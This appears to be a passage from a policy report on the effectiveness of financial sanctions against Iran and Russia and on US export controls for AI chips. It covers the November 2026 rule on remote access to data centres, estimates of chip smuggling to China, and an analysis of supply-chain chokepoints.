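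The negotiators missed their August deadline, and the Treasury has since tightened the sanctions. In November it sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and key personnel to disrupt Iran's hidden payment channels, according to its *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks*. *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports that a Treasury analysis found nearly $15 billion of activity potentially linked to these channels between January 2025 and August 2026. That is about $750 million a month, despite some of the strictest financial sanctions in the world.

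The main dispute is no closer to a settlement. On 12 November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). In an interview reported on 6 December, Iran's foreign minister said Tehran did not trust Washington. He wanted the United States either to meet seven Iranian demands or to build enough confidence to discuss them.

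### Russia after 2014

Russia seized Crimea in March 2014 and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. The United States and the EU demanded that it stop, and EU leaders later tied their main sanctions to the Minsk ceasefire agreements. Western governments considered removing Russia from Swift but chose narrower measures. They barred Russia's largest state banks and several of its energy and arms companies from raising long-term money in Western markets, and restricted sales of some oil technology to Russia.

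Russia's economy shrank by about 2 per cent in 2015, when it faced both sanctions and an oil price that had more than halved. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) later estimated that sanctions took about 0.2 percentage points a year off Russian growth between 2014 and 2018, and that cheaper oil took off roughly three times as much. Russia kept Crimea and did not carry out the Minsk agreements. Defenders of the sanctions argue that they may have discouraged a larger offensive in 2014, which is possible but cannot be tested.

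Fishman advises governments against tightening sanctions step by step, because the target adapts between steps. Russia had eight years to adapt, and in that time its central bank built up reserves of about $640 billion and sold most of its US government bonds. When the Biden administration warned of "swift and severe consequences" for an invasion of Ukraine, Moscow had reason to think it could cope with them. The threat did not deter Russia, which invaded on 24 February 2022.

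### Russia after 2022

The G7 governments and the EU now demanded that Russia withdraw. Within days they immobilised about $300 billion of its central bank reserves, which Russia still owned but couldn't use. The EU ordered Swift to disconnect seven Russian banks in March and three more in June. The United States cut off Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, from its American correspondent banks and froze the assets of several other Russian banks.

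Western sanctions on Russia left the energy trade largely open. Sberbank and Gazprombank stayed on Swift in March 2022 because European customers paid for Russian oil and gas through them. A US licence also allowed energy payments involving sanctioned banks, and the Treasury kept renewing it until March 2025. Western governments exempted these payments, the ones that mattered most to Moscow, because they feared what losing Russian energy would do to their own economies.

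At first, the rouble lost more than a third of its value in about two weeks, and the central bank more than doubled its interest rate to 20 per cent and restricted transfers abroad. By the end of April, however, the rouble was stronger than before the invasion. By the central bank's first estimate, Russia earned about $227 billion more from trade and other current transactions with the world in 2022 than it spent, roughly three-quarters of the sum that the allies had immobilised.

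The sanctions also did not cause the collapse in output that many people had predicted. In April 2022 the IMF forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year, but it shrank by little more than 1 per cent. It then grew by about 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024 before slowing sharply in 2025. Imports collapsed in the spring of 2022 but largely recovered within a year as Russian companies bought more from China, Turkey and other countries. These figures overstate how well Russians live, because output includes military goods such as the shells fired in Ukraine.

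The allies gradually closed some of the gaps. The EU banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude in December 2022, and in July 2025 it extended its ban on messaging services for certain Russian banks to all transactions with them. The United States froze Gazprombank's American assets in November 2024 and sanctioned the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025. Russia has adapted too. Fishman notes that one of its most prestigious universities now offers a master's degree in evading sanctions. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 sharply raised energy prices, which would also have raised the value of whatever oil Russia could sell.

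By the end of 2025, nearly four years of these measures had not made Russia withdraw from Ukraine. They may have been more effective as denial, leaving Moscow with less money and fewer imports for the war, but that effect is hard to measure.

The reserves have also become less useful for bargaining. In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and to repay the loans from the income on the immobilised assets. In December 2025 the EU made the immobilisation open-ended, so it no longer has to renew the freeze every six months. Both decisions help Ukraine, but as the allies commit the money more firmly to Ukraine, they can less credibly offer to return it to Russia in exchange for a settlement.

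### What losing Swift added

Governments usually removed banks from Swift after or alongside other penalties, so the effect of removal alone is hard to identify. The order of events in Iran gives some indication. Iran still exported 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011, three years after the ban on dollar clearing. Exports fell only after the measures of 2012, and removal from Swift was just one of those. EIA considers the insurance ban particularly effective because it forced even Asian customers to halt imports for a time.

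Access to Swift seems to be of little use by itself. Iranian banks could send messages again in 2016, but European banks did not want their business.

Sberbank faced the penalties in a different order, losing its American correspondent accounts in March 2022 and its Swift connection only in June. For about three months, it could send Swift messages but not dollars. About 80 per cent of Russian banks' foreign exchange business was in dollars before the war, according to the US Treasury, so losing the correspondent accounts probably did more damage than losing Swift.

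Removal from Swift reaches some payments that an asset freeze misses. An EU freeze binds European banks, but it doesn't stop a bank in India from dealing with a Russian bank in rupees. If the two banks arrange their payments over Swift, the EU can close that channel because Swift is a Belgian company, and the banks then have to use slower ones. Exclusion from Swift thus mainly extends the other sanctions to business outside the dollar and the euro.

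Exclusion from Swift has had a smaller measured effect than its reputation suggests. In 2014 the former Russian finance minister Alexei Kudrin warned that losing Swift could cut the country's output by 5 per cent. Output fell much less in 2022, even though Russia's reserves were also immobilised. The two cases are not quite comparable, because Kudrin was considering the removal of the whole country, whereas the EU removed selected banks and left energy payments running.

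### How often sanctions win concessions

Two countries are too few to show how often sanctions work. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, contains the best-known dataset, covering 204 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. They score each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demand and on how much sanctions contributed, then multiply the two scores. A product of 9 or more counts as a success. By this measure, 70 episodes (34 per cent) succeeded.

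The success rate of sanctions varies with the demand. It was 51 per cent for modest changes in policy, about 30 per cent for regime change, and 21 per cent for attempts to stop a military adventure. The last group is the closest match for Russia, but it contains only 19 episodes. In the same data, sanctions worked better against friends than against adversaries.

This method depends heavily on the scorer's judgement. Suppose two researchers both give the outcome of the 2015 Iran agreement a 3. If one thinks sanctions made a substantial contribution (3), the product is 9 and the agreement counts as a success. If the other thinks they contributed little (2), the product is 6 and it counts as a failure.

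In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition, which had reported 40 successes among 115 cases. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand and no other explanation was more credible. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40. In another eight the target never conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear. That left five successes, or about 4 per cent of the 115 cases.

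Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape asked whether sanctions can succeed alone, whereas she and her colleagues had asked whether they contribute alongside other pressure. This difference accounts for most of the gap between 34 and 4 per cent. Pape's test suits a government that wants sanctions to replace force, but it is too strict for one that would use both. It might well exclude the 2015 agreement, because Israel was threatening to bomb Iran at the time.

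Both studies also leave out most threats that worked. If a target gives in to a threat, the government never imposes the sanctions and the case may not enter the data. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets, 40 give in, and 12 of the other 60 give in after being sanctioned. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 12/60, or 20 per cent, although the government got its way in 52 of the 100 disputes. Drezner tested this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), mainly on American disputes over trade, labour and environmental rules, and found that most successes came at the threat stage. However, governments rarely sanction an adversary over issues like these, and the 2022 threat to Russia, the clearest recent one in a major war, failed.

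Later researchers have tried to fill the gap. T. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi (2014) collected 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005. Many of these cases are trade disputes, and the success rate changes considerably depending on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues published in 2020, covers 729 sanctions imposed between 1950 and 2016. The share it counts as successful rose until 1995 and then fell. But the compilers judge success largely from official statements, and governments have an interest in reporting that their policies worked.

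Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho came closest to separating coercion from denial in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016). They divided the UN's targeted sanctions since the early 1990s into about 60 episodes and judged coercion and denial separately in each. The sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10 per cent of episodes and constrained what the target could do in a little over a quarter. The sample is small, and other pressure accompanied nearly all of these sanctions, so the exact rates deserve little weight. But the ranking matches the cases of Iran and Russia, where financial exclusion took away money much more easily than it changed policy.

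A low success rate does not by itself make sanctions a bad choice. David Baldwin argued in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (2000) that a government also has to consider the drawbacks and likely results of the alternatives. Iran now allows a rough comparison with military force. The 2015 agreement kept enrichment within agreed limits, with inspectors present, until 2019. The Arms Control Association reports that after two rounds of bombing, Iran still has nuclear material and inspectors are still asking for access to the tunnels at Isfahan where they think much of it is stored.

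## Pressure on third countries and their companies

The United States can stop an Iranian bank's dollar payments in New York. It has no direct authority over a bank in Dubai or Shanghai that takes on the business, but it can cut off that bank's own access to dollars for doing so. It now treats data centres in much the same way, so a company in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips has to follow American rules about its customers.

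### Threats to foreign banks

In June 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for clients in those countries. Its penalty of $8.97 billion exceeded that sum, and the French government called it disproportionate. New York's regulator could have closed the bank's branch there, which would probably have cost the bank far more, but it only suspended some of the bank's dollar clearing for a year.

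Secondary sanctions penalise foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned target, even when the dealings have no link to the sanctioning state like the New York payments that let American prosecutors charge BNP. President Biden's order of 22 December 2023, for example, lets the Treasury freeze a foreign bank's American assets or close its correspondent accounts if the bank handles a significant transaction for Russia's military-industrial base, even if the payment is in yuan or lira. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that base to include everyone it had sanctioned under its main Russia programme, Sberbank among them.

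A bank in Istanbul therefore had to decide whether its Russian customers were worth more than its dollar business with the rest of the world. Trade fell before the Treasury had penalised any bank under the order. Turkish exports to Russia were about a third lower in early 2024 than a year earlier. Chinese exports to Russia, which had grown by almost half in 2023, fell by about 16 per cent in the year to March 2024. Russia's central bank reported that imports dropped by 8 per cent in the second quarter and blamed payment problems. Banks had also become wary of handling payments for ordinary goods. The same over-compliance had kept European banks out of Iran.

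The order's effect on trade volumes did not last everywhere. Chinese exports to Russia rose by about 4 per cent in 2024 as a whole, as importers found other banks and intermediaries. Some of the spring decline may also have had other causes, such as weaker Russian demand for Chinese cars after the 2023 boom. On this evidence, the order made trade with Russia slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

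### Goods made abroad with American technology

For chips, the main instrument is the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign manufacturer needs an American licence if it makes an item using American software or technology, or equipment derived from it, and the item is going to a country, buyer or use that the rule covers. This applies even if the item never enters the United States.

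Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, so their chips almost always meet the first condition of the foreign direct product rule. In 2020 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau applied the rule to Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company that September. The bureau extended the rule to advanced AI chips for China in 2022 and to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

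In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, sorted countries into three tiers. Close partners, which according to JD Supra included Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips fairly freely. Buyers in certain transactions had to certify that they would not pass the chips on outside this group or rent out access to them there. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely shut out.

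Most countries fell into the middle tier, where the rule capped what each could import. The basic national limit for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). At about 16,000 TPP per chip, that is roughly 49,000 H100s, fewer than a single large American data centre can hold. Companies could get larger allowances by meeting security conditions. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models.

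The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that officials had written the rule without formally consulting the industry, and disputed their claim that the vast majority of AI technology would be unaffected. Allied governments also protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no evidence of whether the tiers would have worked.

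### Renting instead of buying

Dropping the rule left an older gap open. Companies with a Chinese parent could rent the advanced chips that exporters needed a licence to sell them. The licence requirement has applied since November 2023, wherever the buyer is located, and the bureau confirmed it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) because exporters were unsure whether it still applied. Renting was not covered because, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014.

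Congress has considered giving the bureau explicit power over such access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported resistance from industry and from foreign governments wary of American authority over a cross-border service.

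The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. On 16 November 2026 it released an interim final rule on chip controls, which took effect three days later and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the bureau's announcement (2026) credits the Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

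The rule controls the chips inside a data centre, not the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant amount of compute to certain customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, defines these customers as companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The definition therefore includes a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

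"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, the combined power of 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000) or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Training a leading model can take 10,000 chips or more, so the threshold covers customers using far fewer, including many that only want to run models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit also applies across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as one system.

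A Malaysian operator might rent 500 H100s to that Singapore subsidiary at one site and 400 at another. The first site provides 8 million TPP and the second 6.4 million, so each is below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.4 million and the operator needs a licence.

The operator can't avoid this by finding its Chinese customer after the chips arrive, because a later change of use also requires a licence. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't help either. Export rules often ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster finds no such allowance here. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

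Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they face future export restrictions. The bureau will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, which is unsurprising given what the bureau said about cloud computing in 2009.

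A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The bureau considers the risk of diversion, meaning resale to barred buyers, higher than normal in these countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reporting as monthly. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore get chips without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one.

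The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule but, according to Morrison Foerster, keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. It gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a design from a restricted customer is not a controlled AI chip.

The Commerce Department warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips, or lower their standing in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them.

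### How close this comes to secondary sanctions

In its legal basis, the data centre rule is closer to the BNP case than to the 2023 order on Russia. The bureau claims authority over a chip because American technology went into it, much as prosecutors claimed authority over BNP's payments because they went through New York. The rule would not cover a data centre whose chips were made without American technology, though few such chips exist. The 2023 order, by contrast, could apply to a bank that paid a Russian arms supplier in yuan.

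The threats against countries, by contrast, are very like secondary sanctions, except that the target is a state. An import restriction on Malaysian goods would hurt furniture makers who have never handled an AI chip, in order to make their government police the businesses that have.

The rule is also broader than most sanctions. A sanctions list names particular people and companies, whereas the parent test covers almost any Chinese company that rents enough compute for something other than recommendations. The rule is more flexible too, because the bureau can approve individual cases and so can offer access in exchange for cooperation. The United States did something similar in 2012 when it exempted countries that cut their purchases of Iranian oil.

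Companies reacted much as banks do. The rule requires licences for shipments to Southeast Asia but does not ban them. Yet *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a press report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. It also relays reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not ship servers already on order, and that banks put loans for related projects on hold. If these reports are right, over-compliance spread from the chip trade to finance within about two weeks.

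Governments in the region have mostly cooperated. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes an official statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links to the country to get round other countries' laws. Malaysia's trade minister said data centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

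On 24 November the United States added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List. American companies now need a licence to sell technology to Megaspeed (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). The Malaysian government is going further. Its investment authority will advise data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

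Malaysia had a lot to lose, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of approved investment and Chinese investors for about 38 billion, so siding with China would have been expensive. But complying with the rule will be expensive too. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. Within days of the rule, an unnamed former project manager guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built.

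### What a bank sees and what a chip seller sees

A correspondent bank in New York sees every payment it handles before the payment settles, with the names of the payer, the recipient and their banks, and keeps the record for years. After the first sale, a chip seller knows only what the buyer reports or what its own staff find on a visit.

Megaspeed illustrates the problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023. When Nvidia counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000, or 37 per cent, outside the count, a gap that a bank would notice in its ledger within a day. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these processors went to China, and US and Singaporean authorities are still investigating.

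Governments have tried to track AI chips by monitoring deliveries. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). A shipment check shows that servers arrived, but not where they are six months later.

Banks see the names on a payment, but those names may belong to front companies, through which Iran still moves hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Banks do keep a complete record of payments that investigators can go back to, while nobody keeps an equivalent record of who holds each chip.

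Rented compute is easier to follow. A data centre operator knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but has difficulty working out who the customer really is. Tan cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. According to that report, YTL's tenant was a local company with a Singaporean parent, and Alibaba was the tenant's customer.

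The ultimate-parent test alone doesn't settle such cases, because Alibaba did not need to own Speedmatrix to use its chips. The rule therefore also covers indirect access and requires data centres to check who owns and controls their customers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed's ownership as a web with possible ties to China. Large banks have departments for untangling such structures, but few data centre operators do.

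### How much compute reaches China

No official count of smuggled chips exists, so all published figures are estimates from partial evidence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gave the first detailed estimate, using a probabilistic model built from known cases, with the number of sellers in China and how many chips each moved. The median estimate for 2024 was around 140,000 chips, or about 10 per cent of the AI training compute China acquired that year. The plausible range for that share was 1 to 40 per cent.

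Epoch AI estimates that diverted chips in China amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The estimate combines two methods. The first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimated how many chips resellers in China had handled and gave a median of about 700,000.

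The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators find one smuggled chip in four, 100,000 known chips mean that 400,000 were smuggled. The total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and one million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers any rate in that range plausible and uses a median of 25 per cent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

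| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Smuggled chips | 2024 | about 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| ChinaTalk, cited by Epoch AI | Smuggled chips | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled chips | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI, trade data | Unexplained server trade, Malaysia to China | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion |
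| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | as of December 2026 | more than 1.5 gigawatts |

The first three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took several of its assumptions about resellers from the same work.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, find a much larger gap for Taiwan, with China recording imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where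 it first sends them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that can legally be sold to China. Nanos and colleagues infer from the average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per server that many are AI servers, and they estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

Their headline figure of 1.5 gigawatts rests partly on private data. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the true total in H100 equivalents is probably higher. This is well above Epoch AI's median, but the two estimates may not conflict, since the higher one covers most of an additional year. Demand for smuggled chips also depends on what China can buy legally. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased licensing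 for some chips in January.

Much less is known about rented compute, which was mostly legal until November and is left out of the smuggling estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it can use remotely. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million without those chips, but both totals are too uncertain for the difference to be a reliable estimate of rented compute. Applications under the new rule may give the US government its first systematic information on these rentals, though data centres that avoid or hide Chinese customers will not apply.

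The rule leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Why allied agreement matters

The United States could impose the November rule alone because Malaysia and Singapore have no other source of comparable chips in large numbers. During the Cold War, it usually needed allies to control technology, because European and Japanese companies made many of the same goods. In 1949 it and several allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, which eventually had 17 members. The members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Decisions had to be unanimous, and each government enforced them under its own laws.

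The United States did badly when it went beyond what its allies had agreed. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration withdrew the restrictions in November. The restrictions relied on a legal idea close to that of today's foreign direct product rule, but in 1982 the companies' own governments were prepared to protect them.

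Agreement did not guarantee enforcement either. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the control systems. Both sales broke COCOM's rules, but the committee had no power to punish anyone. After the sales came to light in 1987, Japan and Norway tightened their controls and Congress barred some of the companies' products from the United States. COCOM closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member make its own licensing decisions and includes Russia, so it is of little use for controls aimed at Russia or China.

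The COCOM problem recurs with chipmaking tools, because the Netherlands and Japan make some of the most important ones. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China before either country had agreed to do the same. A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), describes how toolmakers in third countries used such unilateral controls to win Chinese customers. American companies lost sales, and the controls hurt China less than intended.

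Japan introduced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for more of ASML's machines that September. The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls* describes the October 2023 update to US rules as bringing them into line with the Japanese and Dutch ones.

The December 2024 update offered allies a more direct bargain. It extended American licensing to more foreign-made equipment but exempted countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that had adopted similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The exemption lets the Japanese and Dutch governments license their own companies' exports. If they relaxed their controls, the United States could withdraw the exemption, and they would lose some of that power.

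## How chip controls differ from financial sanctions

A Russian bank that loses its American correspondent banks loses its only good route to dollars. A Chinese AI developer that can't buy Nvidia chips can still buy chips from Chinese manufacturers or rent foreign chips over the internet. A government that wants to deny China compute has to obstruct all three routes, and each depends on different companies in different countries.

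### Testing each layer

Fishman's three tests of a chokepoint are dominance, a lack of short-term substitutes, and much greater harm to the target than to the user. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, add two conditions: the user must have authority over the hub, and must have institutions that can use it. Dollar clearing meets all five, but the layers of the compute supply chain meet them to varying degrees.

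The United States is strongest in chip design. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and its main rival, AMD, is also American, so the Commerce Department can control both companies' exports directly. China has substitutes, but not enough. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The controls cost Nvidia money, since China provided about 13 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2025. But demand elsewhere exceeded supply, so Nvidia could sell other customers much of the supply that China didn't get.

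TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on a 2023 source. Taiwan's government has first authority over the company, but the American foreign direct product rule also binds it. TSMC's revenue kept growing after it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

Even a country that seized TSMC's factories could not run them for long. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, point out that the most advanced production lines need Dutch lithography machines, German lasers and optics, mostly American design software and Japanese chemicals. Production stops if any of these is missing, so a government needs authority over only one of them to stop it. This makes denying chips much easier than guaranteeing a supply.

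Lithography is such a step, but the Dutch government has authority over it. ASML may not sell its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China, and Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, attributes this to American pressure on Europe. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030. ASML still sells China older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, and a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, aims to end those sales. The result of Fishman's test of relative harm differs between the two countries, because the United States would gain most of the strategic benefit while a Dutch company would lose the sales.

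High-bandwidth memory comes from three companies, two South Korean and one American. Akimitsu divides 10,000 by the concentration index to get an equivalent number of equal-sized companies. Memory's score of 4,174 works out to about 2.4 companies, compared with 1.2 for advanced packaging. The United States extended its licensing to this memory in December 2024. Nvidia's chips come with their memory attached, so the control mainly affects the chips China makes itself. China already has a large producer of ordinary memory, CXMT, so a Chinese substitute is probably closer than one for lithography.

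By the same method, the cloud market's score of 1,410 is what a market of about seven equal companies would have. This understates how far the market could serve as a chokepoint, because the index treats companies as independent, while a government can give the same order to every company under its authority. Epoch AI finds that the five largest American owners of AI compute held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Counted as one supplier, they alone would add 0.71² × 10,000 = 5,041 to the index. Owning compute is not quite the same as selling cloud services, since Meta mostly uses its chips itself, but the calculation shows why a customer with a choice of providers may still depend on one government.

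China has large cloud companies of its own, but they lack advanced chips. A country without such companies would find American cloud services harder to replace. Until the rule of November 2026, the United States also lacked a clear legal way to stop Chinese companies from renting these services, so cloud services met the condition of authority better than the condition of institutions.

| Layer | Dominant supplier? | First legal authority | Time for China to find a substitute | Who loses sales |
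|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Yes, Nvidia | United States | Weaker chips available now, in limited numbers | Nvidia, AMD |
| Fabrication | Yes, TSMC | Taiwan | Years, partly because of lithography | TSMC and its customers |
| EUV lithography | Yes, ASML | Netherlands | 2030 or later | ASML |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies together | South Korea, United States | Probably a few years | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
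| Cloud services | Only if US companies count as one | United States | Short for the service, longer for the chips behind it | US cloud companies |

The lithography date comes from Pham and Scholten, while the times for fabrication and memory are rougher judgements. All of these estimates are for China. Malaysia or Brazil would need far longer to replace any of these layers.

Akimitsu argues that losing the supply at such layers is a much greater danger than a higher price. If a part makes up 2 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price adds only 2 per cent to that cost, but without the part the manufacturer can't finish the product.

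### Payments stop, chips keep working

Two equally concentrated markets can give a government very different powers. Gambacorta (2026), in *Chokepoints in global supply chains*, compares rare earths with hard disk drives and concludes that the consequences of a chokepoint depend on its nature. The most important difference between payments and chips is how long a target can keep going after being cut off.

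Payment access is a flow that a bank needs every day, whereas chips are a stock that remains after deliveries stop. If a bank's New York correspondent closes the bank's account on Monday, the bank can't send dollars through that account on Tuesday. A data centre that stops receiving chips can still do as much work as before with the ones it has, unless someone can disable them remotely.

Governments also hold stocks of dollars, but usually in accounts abroad that other governments can freeze, as happened to Russia's central bank in 2022. Most of China's chips, by contrast, are in China. In *Chokepoints* (Anderson and Fishman, 2025), a podcast interview, Fishman says the head of the Treasury's sanctions office can now put more pressure on a country by signing a document than a warship outside its port once did. The Commerce Department can stop future chip shipments with a signature too, but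 that has no effect on chips already delivered.

To see how the pressure builds, suppose two countries start with a million chips each. One of them, the target, then gets no more chips, whether imported, smuggled, made domestically or rented, and retires 200,000 a year until it has none left after five years. Its rival replaces the chips it retires and also doubles its stock every year. Newer chips are counted by their computing power, so one that is twice as fast counts as two.

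After one year the target has 800,000 chips, 80 per cent of its original stock, and the rival has 2 million. The target's stock has therefore fallen from 100 per cent of the rival's to 40 per cent. After two years the target has 600,000 chips, 60 per cent of its original stock, and the rival has 4 million, so the target has 15 per cent as many chips as the rival. After *t* years, for *t* up to five, the ratio of the target's compute to the rival's is (1 − *t*/5) ÷ 2*ᵗ*.

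This decline depends mostly on how fast the rival builds, and less on how long the target's chips last. Even if the target never retired a chip, its compute would fall to 50 per cent of the rival's after one year and 25 per cent after two.

| Assumption changed | Target's compute relative to rival's, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 15% |
| Rival triples its stock each year | 27% | 7% |
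| Target loses 9% of its remaining chips each year, with no other retirements | 46% | 21% |
| Target replaces every chip it retires | 50% | 25% |

Yearly doubling is a cautious assumption by recent standards, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the global total by adding up chip sales, so the figure may include some chips that no longer work.

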